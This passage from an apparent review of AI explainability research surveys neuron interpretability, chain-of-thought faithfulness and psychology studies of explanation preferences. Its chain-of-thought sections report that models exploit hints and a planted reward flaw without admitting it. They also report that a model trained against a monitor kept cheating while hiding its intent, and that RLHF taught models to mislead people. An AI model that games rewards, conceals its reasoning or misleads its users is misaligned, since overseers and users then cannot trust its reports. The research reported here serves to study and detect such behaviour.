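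His main example is the cat-and-car neuron. After looking at the images again, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

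Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of concepts develop through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Unlike superposition, which groups concepts because they don't interfere with one another, recursive generalization groups them because they are related, so a person has some hope of working out the connection.

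He blames the remaining difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1 on its design and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% of them were easy to interpret after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

For language models, his figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large model with public weights. In this type of model, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign can have its own meaning, so the audit counts the two "poles" separately. An estimated 90% or so of poles have one main function, often with small offshoots, roughly another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

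Press coverage often compared the 90% with 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI explained 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both the models and the standards differ. The 2023 project asked one language model to describe each neuron and another to predict its activations from the description, and counted only descriptions that predicted well. The closest comparison is on GPT-2 XL itself, where Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error could move that figure by about four percentage points either way, and how loosely he defines "one main meaning" could move it much further.

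Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made that criticism. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and that several of the example neurons still looked polysemantic to him. A person with enough imagination can find something in common between almost any two things, so if "one job" can cover both "iy" and "do it yourself", a high score partly measures the ingenuity of whoever writes the descriptions.

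A description can meet this objection by predicting something new. "V shapes" gives reason to expect a response to a pool table, which "cats and cars" does not, and it also predicts no response to a snail's shell. Cammarata gives a similar case from a language model. A neuron that fired mostly on "pr" also fired on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

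In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to test descriptions of neurons systematically. They had AI agents write the descriptions, then scored the descriptions on tasks such as simulating a neuron's activations and composing text that would activate it. They also compared neurons with random directions in the same network, to guard against a method that finds meaning in anything. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. However, some of their neurons have more than one mode, including a "Colorado" neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

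More support came in November 2026 from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic. They studied what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John", but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

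A neuron always adds the same pattern of numbers to the network's running total, scaled up or down and sometimes with the signs reversed. If it represented two unrelated concepts, it would therefore tend to push the model towards both at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

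Together, the three pieces of work make it less plausible that neurons in large language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures. They do not establish how much superposition occurs, and the essay has not been peer reviewed.

A model with readable neurons would still be complex. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 of these neurons in each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. At one line per pole and 50 lines per page, a complete glossary would take about 65,000 pages, and between 65,000 and 130,000 poles (2–4%) would have no explanation. The glossary would also not cover how the neurons combine. In Nanda's example, as reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

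Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, because each identified neuron limits what its neighbours could mean. He also thinks that "deception" will turn out to consist of many finer parts, so researchers should map the whole network before looking for it. AI agents could do most of the reading. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, imagines that with much better interpretability, engineers could continuously monitor a model's internals during use, though he stresses that Cammarata may be wrong. Even if this worked, someone would have to condense the results before a loan officer could read them, and the summary would need its own test of faithfulness. Some developers try to avoid the problem by training language models to be interpretable from the start.

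### How often a model admits to using a hint

Reading the model's own words takes much less work than tracing its features. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each token in the chain becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain can contribute to the answer. The explanation of 36 + 59, by contrast, was written after the model had already produced 95.

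A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, a problem it couldn't calculate directly. The user added that he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, but the cosine is actually about 0.76, which gives 3. The attribution graph showed that the model had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get a cosine that would fit, although its written steps presented the cosine as calculated first.

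Researchers can't trace every answer like this, but they can test for the same thing without looking inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were fairly harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. Others were more troubling, such as a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

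Suppose a model answers C without a hint and A with a hint that points to A. If it switches to the hinted answer much more often than chance would produce, the hint must have affected its answers, whatever its chain of thought contains. Chen and colleagues measured how often models acknowledged using the hint in their chain of thought when they switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on a harder set of questions.

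The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, at roughly 2,000 tokens against 1,400 for Claude, so brevity doesn't explain why they omitted the hint. They often contained an elaborate argument for the hinted answer. This is worrying because users tend to be more confident in long answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a planted flaw. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

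These percentages apply to cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning is false. A model can also copy an answer from a hint without writing out any reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that this makes the test unrepresentative. When METR used hints too complicated to exploit without working something out, the models' chains of thought almost always showed that they had used the hints.

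Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful explanations without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and checked whether a model systematically gave the same answer to both, with an argument for each. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, on 0.04%. The same Claude model scored very badly on the earlier test. This test catches only explanations that contradict each other, so a model with a consistent hidden reason would pass it.

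The tests suggest that a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a calculation with many steps. The model could make a yes-or-no judgment about Ana in one pass through the network, so there is much less need for its written reasons to match the real ones. The lender could run the hint test itself by changing one fact in her application, such as her postcode, and checking whether the recommendation changed while the stated reasons stayed the same.

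### Why readable reasoning depends on training

Developers often judge a chain of thought by its monitorability, or how well an observer can use it to predict or detect the model's behavior. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit most of the computation and still reveal that the model is about to cheat on a test.

By that standard, chains of thought have been very useful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used a second language model to detect cheating by a reasoning model on programming tasks. The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it had only the reasoning model's actions and outputs. After testing a larger set of models, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

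A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may not stay readable. The model first learns to write from enormous amounts of human text, so its early reasoning resembles a person's notes. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, the chain of thought can take any form that leads to good answers. Training might make it clearer or make it terse and strange, because the score doesn't depend on how readable it is.

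Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training made chains of thought more faithful at first, but the rate at which the model acknowledged hints levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones.

Baker and colleagues trained a model using a grader that also read its chain of thought and penalised anything objectionable. With enough training, the model stopped writing about its intention to cheat but continued to cheat. A lender that rewarded its model for writing reasons that customers accept would run the same risk. The model's explanations would become more acceptable, but the lender would lose one of its ways of finding out why the model refused applicants.

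Developers can reduce this pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the grader. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but it also reported that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. If the graders never saw the chain of thought during Astra's training, hiding it is not enough to preserve monitorability, and something else about how the model was made or how capable it was must have caused the decline.

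Developers therefore have to protect readable reasoning while they train a model and measure it again before each release, because they can't easily restore it afterwards. If a finished model's chain of thought turns out to be uninformative, the developer can use another model to write a better-looking one, but that would have the same problems as other post-hoc explanations. The developer can also look inside the network for the real computation, but for now that search often fails.

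## Psychological experiments on the preference for simple explanations

People who receive an explanation of an AI system's output usually can't check it against the system, so they have to judge it by its own features, including how many causes it mentions. Psychologists began studying these judgments well before the current interest in AI, often using invented diseases because nobody has prior beliefs about how common those are.

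### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine being doctors on a planet called Zorg. An alien named Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the soreness, a Humel infection causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either. The students had to choose the most satisfying explanation for Treda's symptoms.

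When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone over the other two diseases together. This choice is reasonable because, if each disease independently affected one alien in ten, one in ten would have Tritchet's syndrome but only one in a hundred would have both of the others. Many students gave this kind of reason, while others said that one disease was enough to explain both symptoms.

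To find out whether people prefer simplicity beyond what the probabilities justify, Lombrozo gave 144 more students the number of aliens with each disease, out of a population of 750. There were eight versions, with 18 students in each. Fifty aliens always had Tritchet's syndrome, but the other two numbers varied. In the most extreme version, 610 aliens had one of the other diseases and 620 had the other:

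- The chance of having Tritchet's syndrome is 50/750, or 6.7%.
- The chance of having both of the others is 610/750 × 620/750 = 0.813 × 0.827, or about 67%.

So about 504 aliens would have the pair of diseases and 50 would have Tritchet's syndrome, making the complex explanation about ten times as likely. Seven of the 18 students (39%) still chose Tritchet's syndrome. Across all eight versions, 71% chose the single disease, although it was more likely than the pair in only one version and equally likely in another.

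Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this. On the next page, 69% of the students correctly solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, but they weren't significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair of diseases.

Lombrozo expressed the strength of the preference as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. She compared the students with an imaginary group that chooses each explanation in proportion to its probability. When the single disease is half as likely as the alternative (odds of 1:2), a third of this group would choose it. Two-thirds of the students did, which corresponds to odds of 2:1, or four times higher. A curve fitted to all eight versions also gave a factor of about 4, with a plausible range from 2.3 to 6. The students behaved as if they had started out about 79% confident in the simpler explanation.

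The table shows how well this describes five of the versions.

| Odds of one disease against two | Choices expected from the odds alone | Choices expected with a 4:1 prior | Students who chose one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Each row has only 18 students, so differences of about ten points mean little. The factor of 4 describes the group, not any particular student. Someone who held a 4:1 prior and always chose the likelier explanation would never choose the single disease at 1:10. The seven students who did must have had a stronger preference or used the numbers in some other way. Seventeen of the 144 students may have misunderstood the instructions, but excluding them only lowers the 79% to 76%.

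### What happens when the probabilities are clear

In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 students watched screens of aliens who had or hadn't tested positive for each disease, instead of reading the totals. The results were similar, with 41% choosing the single disease when it was ten times less likely. Afterwards, the students estimated how common each disease was. The disease in the simple explanation affected about 7% of the aliens they had seen. When the odds were 1:2, students who had chosen the simple explanation estimated 19% on average, while the others estimated 8%. When the odds were 1:10, the averages were 29% and 10%, though that difference was not statistically significant by itself.

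Lombrozo thinks that committing to the simple explanation distorted these students' memory of the evidence, because the two groups' estimates didn't differ when the odds were more favourable to that explanation. If she is right, people who accept an overly simple explanation may also become worse at noticing that the evidence is against it.

The preference almost disappeared when participants didn't have to do the multiplication themselves. At odds of 2:3, Lombrozo told one group that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17% of this group chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the earlier experiment. The pair was only one and a half times as likely, so a small advantage was enough once people could see it. Another group didn't get this figure but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In that group, 46% still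 chose the single disease, so changing the question had much less effect than supplying the number.

Later work suggests that clear numbers don't always remove the preference. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, told 233 people what percentage of aliens had the single disease, what percentage had the pair, and how often each produced the symptoms. On a 100-point scale, people rated the simple explanation 13 points more probable than these figures could account for, and 24 points more satisfying. In a companion study where people had to estimate the figures themselves, the gap was about 28 points for both ratings.

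Better information therefore halved the effect on how probable people thought the simple explanation was, but barely changed how satisfying they found it. Users who rate an AI explanation as satisfying on a questionnaire may likewise be reporting a preference for simplicity that would remain even if they knew exactly how likely the explanation was to be true.

### Counting unexplained causes

In the experiments so far, the simpler explanation has fewer causes in total and fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo separated these two measures in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. They give the example of someone who is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. One explanation is that the insomnia and the poor appetite arose independently. Another is that depression caused both. The second has three causes instead of two, but leaves only the depression unexplained.

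In a version of this choice about aliens, 83% of people preferred the explanation with three diseases, one of which had caused the other two. When people chose between a single disease and a chain in which one disease had caused another, each explanation left one cause unexplained, and 44% chose the chain.

Only 36 people's answers counted, because almost half of the recruits failed checks of whether they understood the instructions. Participants might also have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together by chance. A follow-up addressed this by showing 291 people how often each combination occurred. These participants still chose the common-cause explanation more often than its frequency justified, as if they had started out 69% confident in it. In the chain version, their choices followed the frequencies.

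So people may not find a short list of features simple. Suppose Ana's lender tells her, "You changed jobs and were short of money for a while, so you have a short job history and a missed payment." This mentions more facts than a two-item feature attribution but traces both items back to one event. If the result with aliens also holds here, she will probably prefer this explanation.

The story might describe Ana's life accurately without describing how the model worked. The network may have no information about why she missed the payment, and may have added up the effects of the two items as though they were unrelated. A language model that writes explanations for customers could easily supply such a common cause, since human writers often do.

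### Overlooking what is absent

*Inside Ockham's Razor*, a later paper by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, investigated why people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Its three studies, with 982 participants, tested whether people pay attention only to the causes described as present in an explanation and ignore those described as absent.

One problem concerned a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the slowness, and a winding malfunction causes only the skipping. Participants compared two explanations:

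- The clock has misplaced spring-plugs, but not worn gears or a winding malfunction.
- The clock has worn gears and a winding malfunction, but not misplaced spring-plugs.

If each fault occurs independently in 80% of the museum's clocks, the probabilities are:

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 for the spring-plugs alone

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for the gears and winding

The second explanation is four times as likely because it requires only one common fault to be missing, while the first requires two. If each fault occurs in only 20% of clocks, the two probabilities swap. Anyone who considers the whole explanation should therefore prefer the simple one when faults are rare and, just as strongly, the complex one when they are common.

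Participants gave ratings from −5 to 5, with positive numbers favouring the simple explanation. The average rating was 1.84 when faults were rare and still 1.13 when faults were common. Among participants whose answers could show a pattern, 43% favoured the simple explanation throughout, and only 14% switched to the other explanation when faults were common, as they should have. Overlooking absent causes was therefore the more common pattern, but far from universal.

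Vrantsidis and Lombrozo then tried to make people notice the absences. In one problem, a factory has three machines that sometimes need oil. Machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, machine B takes only mineral oil and machine C takes only synthetic oil. Workers have used some of each kind from the storeroom. The evidence would look the same if they had refilled only A, only B and C, or all three, so people have little reason to think about which machines the workers left alone.

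In the revised problem, machine A takes 4 ounces of oil, B and C take 2 ounces each, and exactly 4 ounces are missing. Refilling all three would have used 8 ounces, so it now matters which machines the workers didn't refill. The share of participants who correctly changed which explanation they favoured rose from 16% to 34%, and the share who favoured the simple one throughout fell from 63% to 52%.

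A further study described each machine as being in high-power or low-power mode instead of on or off. Both modes used some electricity, so neither was an absence. The bias disappeared from the average ratings. People favoured what had been the simple explanation by 2.19 when high-power mode was rare, and the other by 1.89 when it was common. However, each explanation now described three machines that were all doing something, so neither was simpler. The result fits the theory about absent causes, but it doesn't rule out that a preference for short lists also contributes to the bias.

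These findings are useful for explaining models that rely on combinations of facts. The bank's fraud model flagged a payment when the card was abroad and the phone was not. A customer who reads "We flagged this payment because your card was abroad" has no reason to think about the phone. "Your card was abroad and your phone was at home" tells her where the phone was, which is easier to picture than an absence. These studies did not test explanations of AI models, but a bank could test the two sentences on its customers at little cost.

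### When people want more causes

When questions are about the real world rather than fictional aliens, people often prefer longer explanations. In 2017, Zemla and colleagues tested answers to questions such as why China's population wasn't shrinking after 35 years of the one-child policy. A short answer mentioned that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. A longer one added that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred the longer one. The researchers also tested answers taken from websites such as Reddit, and people tended to rate the more complex explanations as better.

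These results don't directly contradict Lombrozo's. Tritchet's syndrome alone explains all of Treda's symptoms, and the pair of diseases is a rival explanation. But the exemptions don't fully explain China's population, and longer lives are an additional cause. Someone who prefers the fuller answer about China may just think that several things contributed.

In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They wrote short stories about a university, a company, an employee and a baseball team, each with either one detail or three. The university, for example, was having a great year, and the story gave one or three pieces of good news. The study asked 286 people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be. Their ratings averaged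 5.59 for the three-detail stories and 4.95 for the one-detail stories.

Longer stories might simply make people expect longer answers, so another study kept the number of details at two and varied whether the news was consistent. People called for explanations rated 5.67 when the news was a mixture of good and bad, compared with 5.15 when it was all good or all bad. These differences are around half a point, so matching seems to have a real but modest influence.

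The matching theory did less well when people rated explanations that other participants had written. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events, but also by 0.24 points for simple events. If people wanted simple explanations of simple events, the second number should have been negative. The more complex explanations described one or two causes in greater depth rather than adding more causes, so people may have been responding to detail or to better writing.

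Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, try to reconcile the two sets of findings. An explanation can be good because its causes were likely to occur, or because those causes would produce exactly what happened. They argue that people use simplicity as a sign that the causes were likely to occur, and complexity as a sign that the causes would produce exactly what happened.

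They illustrate this with a plane crash. Suppose that the landing system fails on one flight in 1,000, and that the wings and the engine each fail equally rarely. The chance that both the wings and the engine fail is one in a million, so a landing failure is 1,000 times as likely. Now suppose that witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine. If a landing failure would produce both the crash and the smoke only once in 10,000 times, while the other two failures together would always produce them, the odds become

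1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10.

The complex explanation is now ten times as likely as the simple one. In Lombrozo's disease problems, both explanations fit the symptoms perfectly, so added complexity could not improve the fit.

Johnson and colleagues report that people prefer simplicity less strongly when causes only sometimes produce their effects, and when the question is about social rather than physical events. Both conditions hold for many everyday questions, including the one about China. But people don't always take complexity as a sign of a good fit. In Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), participants estimated on average that the single disease had an 81% chance of producing both symptoms, compared with 66% for the pair. A supplementary study reproduced both patterns and traced the difference between them partly to how the problems described the diseases.

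On this account, Ana may expect one reason for a loan refusal if she thinks of the model as a machine with a fixed rule. If she thinks of lending as a judgment about a person's life, she may distrust any explanation that gives only one reason.

### Herman's argument about human ratings

In the 2017 position paper *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, which Gilpin and colleagues cited, Bernease Herman warns that human ratings of explanations reflect people's preferences and habits of thought as well as the quality of the explanation. Developers who choose the highest-rated method may therefore build those preferences into it. Herman contrasts the resulting persuasive explanations with descriptive ones, which aim to be faithful to the model.

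Suppose Ana's lender is choosing between two kinds of explanation. One gives eight reasons and correctly predicts the network's decision for 95% of similar applicants. The other gives two reasons and is right for 80%. If customers rate the short one higher and the lender looks only at ratings, it will choose the short one and count this as an improvement. The ratings will not show that the short explanation is wrong for one similar applicant in five.

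Herman proposes two remedies. The one that seems more practical is to treat description and persuasion as separate tasks. Engineers would first produce the most faithful explanation they could, then adapt it to its audience. The lender could keep the original and measure how much less faithful the adapted version was.

The other remedy is to explicitly build the audience's expertise, preferences and ways of thinking into the explanation method, so that developers can see and control their influence. That requires a good account of what people prefer, which the experiments above don't yet provide. For example, the same person might want one cause to explain an alien's symptoms and four to explain a country's population.

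### Which explanations of AI people prefer

Herman's argument could fail if people do not prefer simple explanations of AI, or if their preferences do not lead developers towards less faithful explanations.

The evidence that people prefer simple explanations of AI is mixed. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon et al., 2021) studied explanations of targeted advertisements and loan decisions, and found that people would tolerate some complexity. Explanations of what would have changed the outcome are popular among researchers but were generally unpopular with participants, who liked them better after bad news such as a refused loan. This fits Ana's situation, since an applicant who has been accepted has little reason to ask what would have changed the decision.

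Preferences also differed between people who tend to deliberate and people who rely on intuition, so an average rating may not describe either group well. However, the study measured which explanations people like, and people can like a complex explanation that is unfaithful.

An earlier experiment, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza et al., 2013), did vary how truthful the explanations were. Participants received explanations of a music recommendation system. When the explanations were heavily oversimplified, participants found them more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. More complete explanations helped participants understand the system and seemed to them worth the effort of reading. This is encouraging because it suggests that users can sometimes tell when an explanation leaves out too much. But these participants could listen to the recommended songs and compare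 them with the explanations, whereas Ana gets one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

People may even be biased towards longer explanations from language models. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Training a model to please these users would probably produce longer explanations, not simpler ones.

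Herman's argument applies to any quality that people reward and that differs from faithfulness, not just simplicity. Other examples are length, confidence and agreement with what people already believe. The expert data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues studied often picked the explanation that matched their intuition.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides better evidence that rewarding models for human approval can make them more persuasive. Wen and colleagues trained language models using rewards based on human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the models' answers. The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The study tested answers to reading and programming problems, not explanations of a model's decisions, but rewarding explanations for approval would create the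 same pressure to persuade.

### The experiment that is missing

In Lombrozo's disease problems, people choose between two sets of causes, at most one of which has to be present, and they know or can work out how likely each is. With AI explanations, people choose between two descriptions of the same calculation. The shorter one may be partly true, or true for most applicants. Its faithfulness to the calculation plays the role that probability plays in the disease problems, but people rarely have any information about how faithful an explanation is.

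None of the studies described here tests whether people will give up a known amount of faithfulness for a simpler explanation of an AI decision. Researchers could test this by adapting the alien experiments. They could show people a two-reason and an eight-reason explanation of the same loan refusal, state how often each matches the model on similar applications, and vary those figures between groups. The results would show how much more faithful the longer explanation has to be before most people choose it. They would also show whether the explanation people judge more accurate is the one they find more satisfying.

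A group that doesn't see the figures would be worth including. When Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases, most of them stopped choosing the simpler explanation. If stating how faithful an explanation is has a similar effect, a lender could reduce the danger Herman describes by printing that figure beside each explanation. If people still prefer the short version, the lender will need to set a minimum standard of faithfulness before asking customers which explanation they like.

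## Experiments on how explanations change human decisions

People can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give people a task with known answers and vary the help they get. Some participants decide alone, some see an AI system's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. The most useful comparison is between the last two groups, because an improvement over people working alone could come entirely from the recommendation.

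Researchers usually measure some of the following:

- accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right
- over-reliance, how often people accept the system's output when it is wrong
- rejection of good advice, how often people overrule the system when it is right
- ability to predict the model, how closely people can guess its output before they see it

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in behaviour. Suppose Ana's lender tests a loan officer on two similar sets of 100 old applications, and the model is correct on 80 applications in each set.

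| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 72 | 12 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Advice with explanation | 76 | 16 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanations leave the officer's accuracy at 80% but raise her over-reliance from 60% to 80%. If the model later worsens and is wrong about 40 applications in 100, and she keeps accepting advice at these rates, she will make 70 right decisions without explanations and only 65 with them.

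### Pricing apartments with a visible model

When people call a model interpretable, they may mean that it uses few inputs or that its workings are visible. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied these two properties separately in experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Two groups had help from a model that used only bathrooms and floor area, and two had help from a model that used all eight facts. In each pair, one group saw the model's weights and the other saw only its output. A fifth group had no model. The smaller model was:

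price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

It therefore priced a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $840,000. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded price for nearly every apartment in the experiment, so differences between the groups had to come from the model's presentation.

Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

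People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they didn't follow it more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model itself.

The last two apartments were traps. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. One trap was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the small model priced at

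3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

That price is far too high for a small apartment where bathrooms take up much of the space. The researchers expected visible weights to help people notice this, but people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't. A later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that people who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average. The other apartment used to test this was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model priced it less accurately than people without one, and seeing the weights made their estimates even less accurate.

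A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, had similar results. People who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, but the biggest gap between any two groups that had a model was only about $4,000, on an average price of $120,000.

### Why visible weights hid the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two explanations for the results on the traps. People who are busy reading the model's weights may not notice that an apartment is odd. They may also have stuck too closely to their earlier guess of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen while they gave their final estimate. People who understood the model guessed that it would predict a high price for the three-bathroom apartment, while those who couldn't see its weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed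 it would allow for the strange layout.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden weights. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's errors in the trap cases.

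The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction. Half of them saw a warning that the trap apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't. Among those who saw the warning, the difference was not statistically significant. Because the difference appeared even without the guessing step, people sticking to their earlier guesses can't fully explain it. Information overload fits the results better, although nobody directly measured what participants paid attention to.

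These participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, and professionals with more at stake might check more carefully. But an unfaithful explanation can't have caused the result, because the weights they saw were the model's actual weights. Making post-hoc explanations more faithful would therefore not be enough to make people notice errors.

The researchers knew how to design the traps because they could read the weights and see that the models overvalued bathrooms. Seeing the model helped specialists looking for a fault but hindered people pricing one apartment after another.

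### What makes an explanation slow to use

If too much information is the problem, designers need to know what to cut. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens and timed people as they used the rules. Of the 900 people they recruited, 367 did well enough on the practice questions to be included in the results.

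The rule sets varied in length, in how often they repeated the same conditions, and in whether they defined new concepts. For example, a lender's rules could define a "settled applicant" as someone who owns a home or has spent two years in the same job, and then use that term in later rules.

Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, while each extra line added about one second. Repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was spelled out each time than when it was given a name, although naming it made the individual rules shorter.

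None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people probably took longer over the complicated rules instead of making more mistakes. A loan officer with a queue of applications may not have the extra time.

People made more mistakes when working out whether changing one fact would change the outcome than when predicting the recommendation itself. Ana has to answer the first kind of question before she reapplies. Even if the lender's rules are readable, it would be kinder to tell her directly that a clean payment record would reverse the refusal.

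### Explanations against a confidence score

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight such studies and found that in all of them the system alone did better than the person and system together. In one, a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the system 74.6%, and the system alone 87.0%. Anything that persuades people to agree with a much more accurate system will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the system.

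Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 recruits judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and the percentage chance it gave of being right, and the rest also saw an explanation. In most of the review groups that saw explanations, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the system. The explanations for the logic questions were short arguments written by a person. On the reviews, participants who simply copied the system could not score high enough to earn a bonus.

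On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding LIME's highlights for the system's chosen answer gave 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

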